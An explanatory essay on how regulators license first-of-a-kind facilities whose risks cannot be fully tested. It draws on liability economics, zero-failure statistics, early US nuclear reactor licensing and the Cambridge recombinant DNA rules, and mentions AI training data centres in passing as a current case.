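# How regulators permit new kinds of industrial facility whose risks cannot be fully tested in advance

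## What a permit has to decide when a facility cannot be fully tested

A permit, or licence, is an authority's prior permission to build or run a facility, with conditions the authority can enforce. Governments require permits for power stations, chemical works, rocket launches and many other activities that could hurt people who have no say in their operation. For an ordinary gas-fired power station, the authority has decades of records from similar stations. A first-of-a-kind facility has no operating record and no close predecessor, and sometimes nobody can fully test it before the authority has to decide. Regulators faced this problem with the first nuclear power reactors in the 1950s, and later with recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists splice together from different organisms), geothermal plants that force water into deep hot rock, and very large rockets. They now face it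 with the data centres that train the most capable AI models.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, while risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A tank of chlorine is a hazard anywhere, but moving it from a town to a desert lowers the risk. An authority considering a permit has to estimate the risk, judge whether it is acceptable and choose the permit's conditions. Legislatures often leave open what level of risk is acceptable. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls for "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define the phrase, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

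### Permission beforehand and liability afterwards

Instead of requiring a permit, a government could make operators liable for any damage they cause. Liability gives an operator a financial reason to prevent accidents, and the operator usually knows its plant better than officials do. Under a permit system, the authority examines the plant before any harm occurs, and the operator may not start without its consent.

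Liability gives an operator less reason to take care when the harm could exceed what the operator can pay. The economist Steven Shavell showed this with a simple model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let x be the cost of the care an operator takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. An operator can lose no more than its assets, y. If it is liable for any accident regardless of fault, and is neutral about risk, it will minimise x + p(x)y instead. When y is far below L, the operator takes less care than is best for society.

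Suppose a $2 million safety system would cut the chance of an accident over a plant's life from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the accident would cost $5 billion, the system prevents $5 million of expected loss and is worth buying. But a company with assets of $100 million can't pay more than that in damages, so the system would save it only $100,000 in expected payments, and it has no financial reason to buy it. The same limit on what a company can pay distorts its decision about whether to build the plant. Shavell gives the example of a utility with about $100 million that builds a reactor capable of causing billions in losses.

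Insurance only partly solves this problem. In Shavell's example, a party with $30,000 that could owe $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on losses it would not have to bear if uninsured, so it may rationally buy no cover. Nuclear operators are liable regardless of fault and normally insure, according to *Safety of Plants*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. But an insurer can reward only the care it can observe. It can check that a safety device is in place, but it may not know how well the operator trains its staff. Shavell found that when the insurer cannot observe care, cover can make the operator less careful. A rule that excuses any operator who took proper care gives stronger incentives in Shavell's model, but it requires a court to know what proper care is, which is uncertain for a first-of-a-kind facility.

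In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell listed four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. In his earlier *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), regulation also falls short, because the regulator lacks knowledge about risk. Both systems are therefore hard to apply to an untried facility whose worst possible accident would be very large. The operator could not pay for the damage, and the regulator knows less about the risk than the operator, who may not know much either.

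### Why a full test may be unavailable

A full test would expose the complete facility to the conditions under which it might fail, often enough to show how frequently it does. Four things can rule that out:

- The accident is too severe to stage: nobody will melt the core of a full-size reactor upwind of a city to see how much radioactivity escapes.
- The accident is too rare to observe: a failure that happens once in 10,000 years of operation will almost certainly not appear in a two-year trial.
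- The behaviour depends on the site or on full scale: a geothermal well under one city gives little idea of how the faults under another will respond to injected water.
- The test is itself the hazard: the only sure way to learn whether an engineered microbe can spread outside the laboratory is to let it out.

Engineers can sometimes get round the first obstacle by testing somewhere remote. In the 1950s and 1960s, they deliberately ran some experimental reactors in Idaho to destruction to check that a sudden surge of power would shut down the nuclear reaction by itself. It did, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. But the tests could not show how often the pumps, valves and staff of a commercial station would fail together.

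### How much a clean record proves

The rarity of failures is the obstacle to full testing that statistics can measure. In 1983 the Canadian statistician Hanley published a paper asking whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. It gave the rule that if n trials produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended this rule to surgeons. Under it, a surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication can rule out, with 95% confidence, only complication rates above about one in ten.

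If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np = ln 20, or about 3. Any failure rate above 3/n would therefore have made the clean run less than 5% likely.

Suppose the limit is one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, proposed this figure as a goal for large-scale fuel melting in 1980 and for severe core damage in 1987 (NRC 1997). By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years to show from experience alone that reactors meet the limit. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years.

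The whole world has not accumulated that much operating experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 18,329 reactor-years to the end of 2019. With 415 reactors in operation in January 2026 (IAEA 2026), the total grows by roughly 400 a year and now stands at about 21,000. In that time, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, an explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in 1986, and three cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The rate is worse than the limit whether these are counted as five reactors (about one in 4,200 reactor-years) or as three accidents (one in 7,000).

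Those rates don't measure the risk of a reactor built today. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* notes that the observed frequency depends heavily on the period chosen, and that technology, operation and regulation changed a great deal after each accident. Estimates from the early 2000s put core damage at one in 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years, but a new design has no operating record of its own. A fleet of 100 identical units would have to run for 300 years without core damage to accumulate 30,000 reactor-years. In 1980 the advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence a melting frequency much below its goal, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, so it also proposed a limit on how often a melted core should lead to a large release. The NRC has treated its safety goals as generic guidance, not as a test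 for individual licences.

The rule of three also uses only the number of trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend starting from a probability distribution that reflects everything else people know, then updating it with the record of trials without a failure. They warn that using a deliberately cautious upper bound can lead to worse decisions later. For instance, an authority that overestimates the risk of a new plant might keep a more dangerous old one running. The advice is sound, but with few or no trials the answer depends almost entirely on the starting distribution, and experts may disagree widely about what that should be for a first-of-a-kind facility.

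### Is a permit decision "trans-science"?

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, called such questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He defined them as questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One example was whether 150 millirems of radiation, close to what regulators then allowed groups of the public each year, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing this directly at 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice. Another was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident, which calculations put at around one in 10 million per reactor-year. Checking that figure would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

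Only part of a permit decision is trans-scientific. Weinberg considered a boiling water reactor whose safety rods all fail just as its turbine trips. What happens next is a scientific question, and everyone agrees that the result would be a catastrophe without further counter-measures. Whether all the rods could ever fail at once is trans-scientific, and qualified experts disagree about it. Weinberg regarded whether to go ahead with a technology, given the evidence at hand, as mainly a question of values for politics to settle. Regulators need answers to all three questions to decide on a permit, but "trans-scientific" best describes the question of how likely the failure is. Weinberg used the word somewhat loosely, since he also applied it to choices of priority within science, which are not questions of fact.

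A letter to *Minerva*, the journal that had published the essay, proposed a useful distinction between questions that science can never answer and those it cannot answer yet. In 1972, engineers disagreed about whether emergency cooling systems would work if a reactor lost its normal cooling, and Weinberg considered this a scientific question that could be tested by experiment. If a regulator treats such a question as unanswerable, it excuses the developer from doing the experiment. A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and wait indefinitely for proof that no experiment could supply.

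Weinberg favoured settling the questions that experiments leave open in formal hearings with cross-examination, like those of the American reactor licensing boards, which had to find "reasonable assurance" of public safety. The lawyer Harold Green objected that members of the public came to these hearings less well informed than the applicant, and that the regulator's staff sided with the applicant. Weinberg replied that applicants, frustrated by slow and painstaking reviews, hardly thought the staff were on their side. This reply is weak, because a slow review can still favour the applicant.

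### What stands in for the test

Regulators usually combine several substitutes for a full test. Engineers can test parts, such as pumps and control rods, and analysts can use the parts' failure rates to calculate one for the whole plant. Weinberg objected that nobody can prove the calculation includes every way the plant could fail. A prototype, a unit built and run to produce safety evidence before the authority approves commercial units, reveals some of what the analysts missed. This works for a jet engine but not for the Aswan Dam, which is too big to build twice and may have to last a century. A reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often something new will fail, costs far less, but the estimate depends on which cases are included, such as which earlier rockets are counted for an untried one like Starship.

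Safety margins and distance, by contrast, don't require an exact probability. An engineer unsure how a new alloy behaves can make the part thicker than it probably needs to be, and an authority unsure whether a plant will explode can require empty land around it. Both cost money, and Weinberg noted that the budget largely determines how much margin an engineer adds. The choice of safeguards also depends on judgement. American power reactors had containment shells, but Soviet engineers long left them off their pressurised water reactors, before changing their minds, because they believed that an accident severe enough to need a shell was not credible and that the shell would not work if one happened.

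### What the regulator needs

Weighing these substitutes against each other takes regulatory capacity, meaning the legal powers, expert staff, information, money and independence to reach a decision and enforce it. Legal powers matter as much after the permit as before it, because an authority that can refuse a plant but cannot later suspend it has to get the permit decision right.

The other components conflict with one another. *Unleashing Innovation* (2016), a paper by Matt Goldberg for the think tank Third Way, argued for quicker reactor licensing. It reports that the law required the NRC to recover its costs from applicants, then at $268 an hour, and that one government-led project for a new reactor type ran up $20 million in fees, with about 500 requests for information, before it applied for a licence. The fees that funded the regulator were thus a barrier to new developers. One of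 the NRC's commissioners acknowledged "knowledge gaps" about designs not cooled by ordinary water. Developers could fill those gaps, but relying on them makes the regulator less independent. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts some loss of independence by letting approved manufacturers do part of the safety testing, though it makes the final decision itself.

### Staged permission

Goldberg also describes a deadlock in which the regulator cannot write suitable rules without experience of the new reactor, and the developer cannot supply that experience without the regulator's approval. One way to break the deadlock is staged permission, where approval is given in steps that each depend on evidence from the last. Drug regulators, for example, allow a new medicine to be tested first in 20 to 80 people, then in hundreds, then in thousands. Hurwitz and Manne argue more generally in *Regulating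 into Uncertainty* that regulators rarely have enough information when they decide, so regulation should itself produce more.

Suppose a company wants to store hydrogen in a salt cavern at twice the pressure anyone has tried. The regulator first allows it to drill and install instruments, with no gas. Next the company may fill the cavern to a quarter of the planned pressure and empty it, 30 times. Work must then stop at a hold point until the regulator has studied the leak records and agreed that it may continue. The company can go on to half pressure on the same terms, and then to full pressure. Throughout, it must stop filling at once if the ground above the cavern rises by more than a stop threshold, a measured value fixed in advance, which here is 10 millimetres.

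By the rule of three, thirty cycles without a leak rule out only leak rates above about one in ten, and only at the pressure tested. The salt might crack suddenly at a pressure the early stages never reached, or slowly over 20 years. A drug trial can limit early harm to a few volunteers, but at some facilities the worst accident cannot happen on a small scale. By the last hold point, the company has also spent most of its budget, so a refusal has become very expensive. The authority therefore needs a way to act later. It may impose a backfit, which is a new safety requirement on a facility that already has its permit, or it may commit at the outset to reviewing the rule and gathering evidence for the review. *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (International Risk Governance Council, 2015) describes this second approach, called planned adaptation.

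## The first American power reactors, 1956 to 1975

The United States licensed its first commercial nuclear plants in two stages. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also built the country's nuclear weapons, responsible for both promoting the new industry and keeping it safe. The AEC had some experience with reactors cooled by ordinary water, a design the Navy had developed for submarines, but much less with the type that a group of utilities proposed to build near Detroit.

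The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) applied in January 1956 to build a fast breeder reactor, later called Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie. The site was about 35 miles from central Detroit and 30 miles from central Toledo. Most reactors slow down the neutrons that split uranium atoms, but a fast reactor does not. In a breeder, neutrons that escape from the core turn the uranium around it into plutonium, which can also serve as fuel. PRDC's design would make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it consumed, according to *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruling that settled whether the company could continue building.

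### The core melt in Idaho and the committee's doubts

The closest thing to an operating record came from EBR-I, a small experimental breeder that Argonne National Laboratory had run in Idaho since 1951. Designers want a reactor's chain reaction to weaken as the core heats up, so that a rise in power corrects itself. Under some conditions, EBR-I's chain reaction strengthened instead. To investigate, scientists raised the power on 29 November 1955 while sharply cutting the coolant flow. They knew the core might melt and had planned a fast shutdown, but the operator misunderstood the order and began lowering the slow, motor-driven control rods until the chief scientist noticed and triggered the fast shutdown. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, reports that the whole incident took two seconds and that part of the core melted. Analysts later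 traced the surge in power to fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed PRDC's application the following June. It told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at the site without danger to the public. The committee wanted proof that the new core could not have EBR-I's instability, and that pieces of a melted core could not fall together, restart the chain reaction and burst the containment building. It doubted that PRDC could obtain this evidence before its planned start, around 1960, unless the AEC expanded its own research. A larger experimental breeder, EBR-II, could have served as a near-prototype, but construction had not begun.

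Committee members disagreed about how much the planned experiments would settle. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was about 95% confident in them, and said some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50%. But he thought the lack of a prototype was the one serious safety argument against a licence. A prototype would expose questions that engineers had not thought to study in separate experiments. Brooks expected these to include "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety.

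Much also depended on which accidents the designers considered credible. In March 1956, a PRDC physicist calculated that one hypothetical accident would release as much energy as five tons of TNT. The company designed its containment building to withstand an explosion equivalent to 1,000 pounds of TNT, which was more than any expert at the later hearings thought at all likely. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only part of the accident's energy would act as a blast. But nobody could determine by experiment which accident the building should be designed to withstand.

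The AEC's staff agreed that the evidence did not yet show the reactor would be safe to run. They recommended a permit anyway, because they believed PRDC could solve the problems before it finished building. Commissioner Harold Vance argued that waiting for full assurance might delay a very important programme. The commissioners voted three to one in favour, and the AEC issued a provisional construction permit on 4 August 1956. The committee's chairman told colleagues he did not think the AEC had gone against the committee's advice, since it had tied the project to more research.

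The AEC's conduct gave outsiders reason to doubt its independence. In June, while the application was still under review, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. The AEC also refused to give the governor of Michigan the committee's letter. The reviewing staff could not do their own research, so they relied on the committee, the AEC's development division and PRDC for most of their information. In 1957, during the permit hearings, the AEC signed a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research and other help.

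### Building on a provisional finding

Three labour unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit on 31 August 1956. Mazuzan and Walker show that the unions also had political motives, since organised labour wanted the government, not private utilities, to lead the development of nuclear power. But their legal case was about what the AEC had to know before anyone could start building.

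Under its regulations, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could issue a provisional construction permit only if it had enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk, and was satisfied that the applicant would supply the missing information later. Before the reactor could operate, the AEC had to find that the final design gave reasonable assurance of public safety. The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) would then have to raise the power in steps, with a public hearing at each step, before reaching full output.

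The unions argued that the law required the same definite finding of safety at both stages. A federal appeals court agreed, two to one, in June 1960 and ordered construction to stop, but PRDC won a stay and kept building. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, seven to two, in June 1961. Justice William Brennan's opinion held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. Reactor designs were changing quickly, and during construction engineers might solve a problem that had looked insoluble beforehand. The AEC had used the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and Congress knew of this and had not objected.

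Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, pointed to another finding, in which the AEC admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. The AEC had reasonable assurance only that research would show, before the start date, whether it could. This is the dissent's best point, because the AEC could be confident of getting an answer without being confident that it would be favourable. The majority relied instead on the AEC's general finding about this type of reactor, and the unions had not disputed that evidence supported that finding.

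Douglas also objected that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side, and that no agency wanted to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when Congress debated the 1954 Act. The majority replied that PRDC was building at its own risk and that the law barred the AEC from considering the investment when it decided on the operating licence. The advisory committee would have to report publicly before that decision, and the unions could demand a hearing and go back to court. Utilities had complained to Congress that they might build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it, so they did not see the operating licence as a formality.

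The majority's reply about what officials may consider does not address Douglas's worry about what they would want. Finished construction can also change the decision of an official who has no wish to save face. Suppose a plant costs $40 million to build, its electricity would be worth $60 million, and the expected harm from running it is $30 million. Before construction, the plant would leave society $10 million worse off (60 − 40 − 30). Once the $40 million is spent, running the plant brings a gain of $30 million (60 − 30). An official who weighed costs and benefits would refuse the plant before construction and approve it afterward, although the risk had not changed. A fixed safety standard that ignores the plant's value prevents this reversal only if it is precise, and the "adequate protection" standard was imprecise.

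The AEC let Fermi 1 start up, and PRDC tested it at low power for several years. On 5 October 1966, a piece of zirconium lining came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium coolant to part of the core. Two of the 103 fuel assemblies melted. Engineers had added the lining late in the design to stop melted fuel from collecting in a dangerous mass. Brooks had warned about this kind of detail, and none of the experiments on temperature and stability would have revealed it.

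Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a report on reforming nuclear licensing, write that no radiation escaped and that the accident did not seriously test the reactor's layers of protection. They reject a popular book's claim that "we almost lost Detroit". But because the containment never had to hold back a large release, the accident gave little evidence that it could. The company needed more than three years to find the cause, clean up and prepare to restart. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed those preparations in December 1969 (*Report on Enrico Fermi 1*), and the plant closed for good in 1972. The two-step procedure used to license it remained in use, and in 2026 a reactor in Wyoming received a construction permit under it, the first for a commercial reactor project in nearly ten years (Righetti, Lewis and colleagues,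 *Just Nuclear*).

### From distance to containment buildings

The AEC's first reactor safety committee, set up in 1947, relied mainly on empty land. By 1948 it had a formula for the area around a reactor that the operator must control, which it set out in a 1950 report:

R = 0.01 √P

Here R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that a reactor with no containment building would release half of its fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, in a single cloud. A person at the boundary would receive 300 roentgens, a dose that can kill.

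A reactor producing 200 megawatts of heat (200,000 kilowatts) would need a radius of 0.01 × √200,000, or about 4.5 miles. A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would need 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17 miles. Because the radius grows with the square root of the power, the land required grows in proportion to the power, from about 63 square miles for the smaller reactor to about 940 for the larger.

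No utility could control 940 square miles on the edge of a city, and utilities wanted to build close to their customers because long transmission lines were expensive. In the early 1950s, General Electric's designers had shown an alternative to relying on distance when they enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell. Containment then became normal for American power reactors. Consolidated Edison gave its Indian Point reactor two layers of containment because the site was only 24 miles from New York City.

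The AEC still needed a way to decide how much distance a containment building could replace. Its staff, led by Clifford Beck, based their answer on a "maximum credible accident". In a water-cooled reactor, this meant that a large pipe broke, the coolant escaped and the fuel melted, but the containment held. The staff assumed that about 16% of the fission products would reach the air inside the building and 0.1% of this would leak out each day. About 0.016% of the reactor's fission products would therefore escape on the first day, roughly 3,000 times less than the 50% used in the old formula.

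Beck's staff then proposed three distances. A person at the edge of the exclusion area should receive no more than 25 rems to the whole body, or 300 rems to the thyroid, in the first two hours. (The rem measures radiation dose by its effect on the body.) At the outer edge of a surrounding evacuation area, the same limits applied to the dose over the whole accident. The nearest town of more than 25,000 people had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than the outer edge of the evacuation area. The staff included this last distance partly in case a worse accident broke the containment.

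The advisory committee objected to putting these numbers in a regulation because they might give the public a false impression of certainty. Beck's staff admitted that the calculations were partly arbitrary, but considered them better than judging each site from scratch. According to Mazuzan and Walker, companies complained both that the AEC's earlier draft was too vague and that fixed distances would soon be out of date. The siting rule the AEC adopted in 1962 gave applicants a clearer basis for choosing a site, but most of the reduction in distance depended on a containment building that nobody had tested in a real core melt.

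### The worst accident and who would pay for it

In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740) considered what might happen if the containment failed at a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. The study placed the reactor about 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter by anti-nuclear campaigners. In its worst case, half of the fission products escaped into the air.

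A major reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. By 1965 reactors were much larger, and an update that year raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission did not release the update until 1973.

The 1957 study judged a catastrophe extremely unlikely but had no method for calculating the probability. The experts its staff consulted gave guesses ranging from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that would mean anything from one catastrophe every 1,000 years to one every 10 million years. The study was therefore far more useful for showing how much harm a reactor could do than for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

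The possible damage also far exceeded what utilities could pay or insurers would cover. Later in 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. Private insurers would cover the first $60 million, the most they were then willing to offer, and the government would pay up to $500 million more. The cap was 8% of the highest estimate of property damage in the AEC's study, and victims had no guaranteed source of compensation above it.

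In terms of Shavell's model, the Act further weakened a company's financial reason to prevent a very large accident, since others would pay the damages up to the cap and the company would owe nothing above it. The company could still lose its plant, which gave a utility a strong reason to take care, but the safety of people nearby now depended more on the permit. Congress partly recognised this. In response to the Fermi 1 dispute, the same Act required the advisory committee to review every power reactor and made licensing more open.

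### Testing the emergency cooling

As reactors grew, the AEC could no longer be sure that a containment building would survive a melted core. Splitting atoms leaves radioactive material that keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 7% of the reactor's full output. In a 3,000-megawatt reactor this is about 200 megawatts, as much as the AEC had allowed Fermi 1 to produce at full power. If the core lost its coolant, this heat could melt the fuel, which might eventually break through the containment. The AEC therefore came to rely on emergency cooling systems, which would flood the core with water before it could melt.

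Nobody had tested an emergency cooling system on a full-size reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tried one on a small model with an electrically heated core. They opened a break in the piping and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break.

The AEC and the manufacturers argued that the model was too unlike a real reactor to predict how one would behave. The objection was fair, because steam and water flow differently at different scales. But it also meant that the small tests could not have shown the emergency cooling systems to be safe even if they had succeeded. Many large plants were already under construction or in operation, and the AEC's calculations for them assumed that the emergency water would reach the core.

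In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling, and in January 1972 it opened a national hearing on them that lasted until mid-1973. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded by scientists in Massachusetts, cross-examined experts from the AEC and the manufacturers. Some specialists at the government's own laboratories testified that they too doubted the calculations. The hearing, Weinberg's preferred method for trans-scientific questions, exposed disagreements that the AEC's private reviews had not, but it could not establish whether the emergency cooling water would reach the core.

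The AEC's final rule, at the end of 1973, required companies to use deliberately cautious assumptions in their calculations and to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Regulators had already licensed dozens of plants by 1978, when engineers got better evidence by deliberately cutting off the normal coolant to a small working reactor in Idaho. The emergency water cooled the core better than the licensing calculations had predicted. Weinberg had been right that experiments could show whether emergency cooling would work.

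### Calculating the chance of an accident

While the cooling dispute continued, the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how likely a serious accident was. By the time his team finished in 1975, Congress had split the AEC, giving the regulation of nuclear power to the NRC and its promotion to another new agency.

The study, WASH-1400, examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to a fleet of 100. The team began with an event such as a broken pipe and asked at each point whether the next safety system would work. They estimated each system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts, and multiplied the probabilities along each path that ended in a melted core. The resulting estimate was about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

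Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures is valid only if the analyst allows for failures that share a cause. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire or the same maintenance mistake, they will fail together about once in 1,000. Rasmussen's team considered shared causes but had few records from which to estimate how often they occurred.

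The summary claimed much more than the method could support. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, accidents from other causes were about 10,000 times more likely than accidents at nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. This comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, so it left out cancers that would appear years later. The study's worst case included 3,300 early deaths and 45,000 cases of radiation sickness, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group.

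Rasmussen's team had said that their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. In 1978, a review group appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that this range was much too narrow. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but it still thought the method was the best available way to find weaknesses in a plant. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

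The accident at Three Mile Island followed two months later. As Longstreth and colleagues note, WASH-1400 had correctly identified the type of risk that led to it. The study had found that small leaks and human mistakes added more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had focused on. WASH-1400 was therefore more useful for deciding what a regulator should fix than for judging whether the total risk was low enough for a permit.

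### Changing the rules for licensed plants

Much of this evidence arrived after the AEC had issued its permits. During the 1960s its licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by only 50%, so each employee had about four times as much to handle. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for applications made in 1966 to 37.7 months for those made in 1970. *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, Cohen's study of licensing cases from 1966 to 1978, found that the delays came mainly from regulators' unanswered questions about safety rather than from opponents' legal tactics. Many of those questions applied equally to plants already running.

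The 1954 Act allowed the AEC to change the terms of an existing licence. It could order one plant to make a change, or issue a general rule that covered both old and new plants, as it did with emergency cooling. The NRC inherited these powers. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a candle to look for air leaks, set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment. Because a fire like this can defeat several safety systems at once, the NRC later required operating plants to improve their fire protection.

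Such backfits are expensive because a change that would be easy on a drawing, such as moving a cable, may mean shutting down a finished plant for weeks. A backfit can also introduce a new fault, as the late addition to Fermi 1 did. After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued so many new requirements that plant operators complained in a 1981 survey of being distracted from running their plants safely. The companies had an interest in saying so, but staff who are busy with minor changes do have less time for important ones.

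Under a rule it adopted in 1970, the AEC could require a backfit that would add substantial protection. The rule did little to restrain the AEC's staff or, later, the NRC's. In 1985 the NRC tightened it, so that staff normally had to show that a backfit would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justified the cost. A federal appeals court struck down this version in 1987 because it could have let the NRC weigh cost even when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC's 1988 version exempted backfits from these tests if they were needed for adequate protection or to make a plant comply with its existing licence.

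The rule gives a company some certainty about what its permit will require, and makes regulators set priorities. But it also shifts the burden of proof once a plant is licensed. The NRC can refuse a licence until the applicant shows that the plant is safe enough. After granting one, the NRC must itself show that any improvement beyond adequate protection is worth making, often with evidence that only the operator can supply.

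## Recombinant DNA laboratories and factories in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard University planned a laboratory for splicing genes. The council had no scientific staff, whereas the AEC had reactor physicists on its staff when it licensed Fermi 1. Nobody could tell the councillors how likely the work was to make anyone ill, and the biologists in town disagreed about whether it could. The council wrote rules anyway, and other communities copied them. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had regulated the technique, as Scheffler found in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025).

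### What biologists feared

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their chromosome. A biologist can cut a loop open with an enzyme, insert a piece of DNA from another species and return the loop to a bacterium, which copies the loop whenever it divides. The added piece is usually one gene or less, so a bacterium with a frog gene differs from an ordinary one in less than a thousandth of its DNA, as Bernard Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). Talbot was an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

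Biologists mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and they worried that even a single new gene could make it dangerous. It might acquire a gene for a toxin, resistance to an antibiotic, or DNA from a virus that causes tumours, and if the bacteria escaped, they could multiply, unlike a chemical such as chlorine. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off such experiments until someone had assessed the danger.

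In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. They agreed that most of it could go ahead behind suitable barriers, but that a few experiments were too risky for any existing laboratory. They also agreed that protection should be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved. This was an early form of planned adaptation, though no authority yet had the power to enforce it.

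The NIH turned these conclusions into guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 kept air flowing inward through the whole laboratory.
- P4 confined all experiments to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached through glove ports.

The guidelines also graded the organisms. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, biologists weakened K-12 further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million would maintain the spliced DNA outside the laboratory. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a combination of physical and biological containment, and prohibited the most dangerous types.

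Only institutions with federal research money had to comply with the NIH guidelines. The NIH also paid for much of the research it was overseeing, so it had a conflict of interest similar to the AEC's. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house, and private companies remained free to ignore the guidelines.

### A jury of residents

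Harvard planned a P3 laboratory and announced a public meeting about it in a newspaper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biology professors objected to the laboratory on safety grounds. After a local weekly published the story in June 1976, Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years over parking and new buildings, called hearings. In *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), MIT's recording of the hearings, he tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room are laypeople.

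Vellucci asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town, and what Harvard put down its drains. These questions were more about the site than the biology, and they suited the council's powers, since Massachusetts towns could already prevent activities that might injure public health. On 7 July the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to *Current Opinion* (1976) from Science for the People, a left-wing group whose members had helped raise the alarm. The moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, and the council later extended it by four months (The Harvard Crimson, *Red Tape and DNA*).

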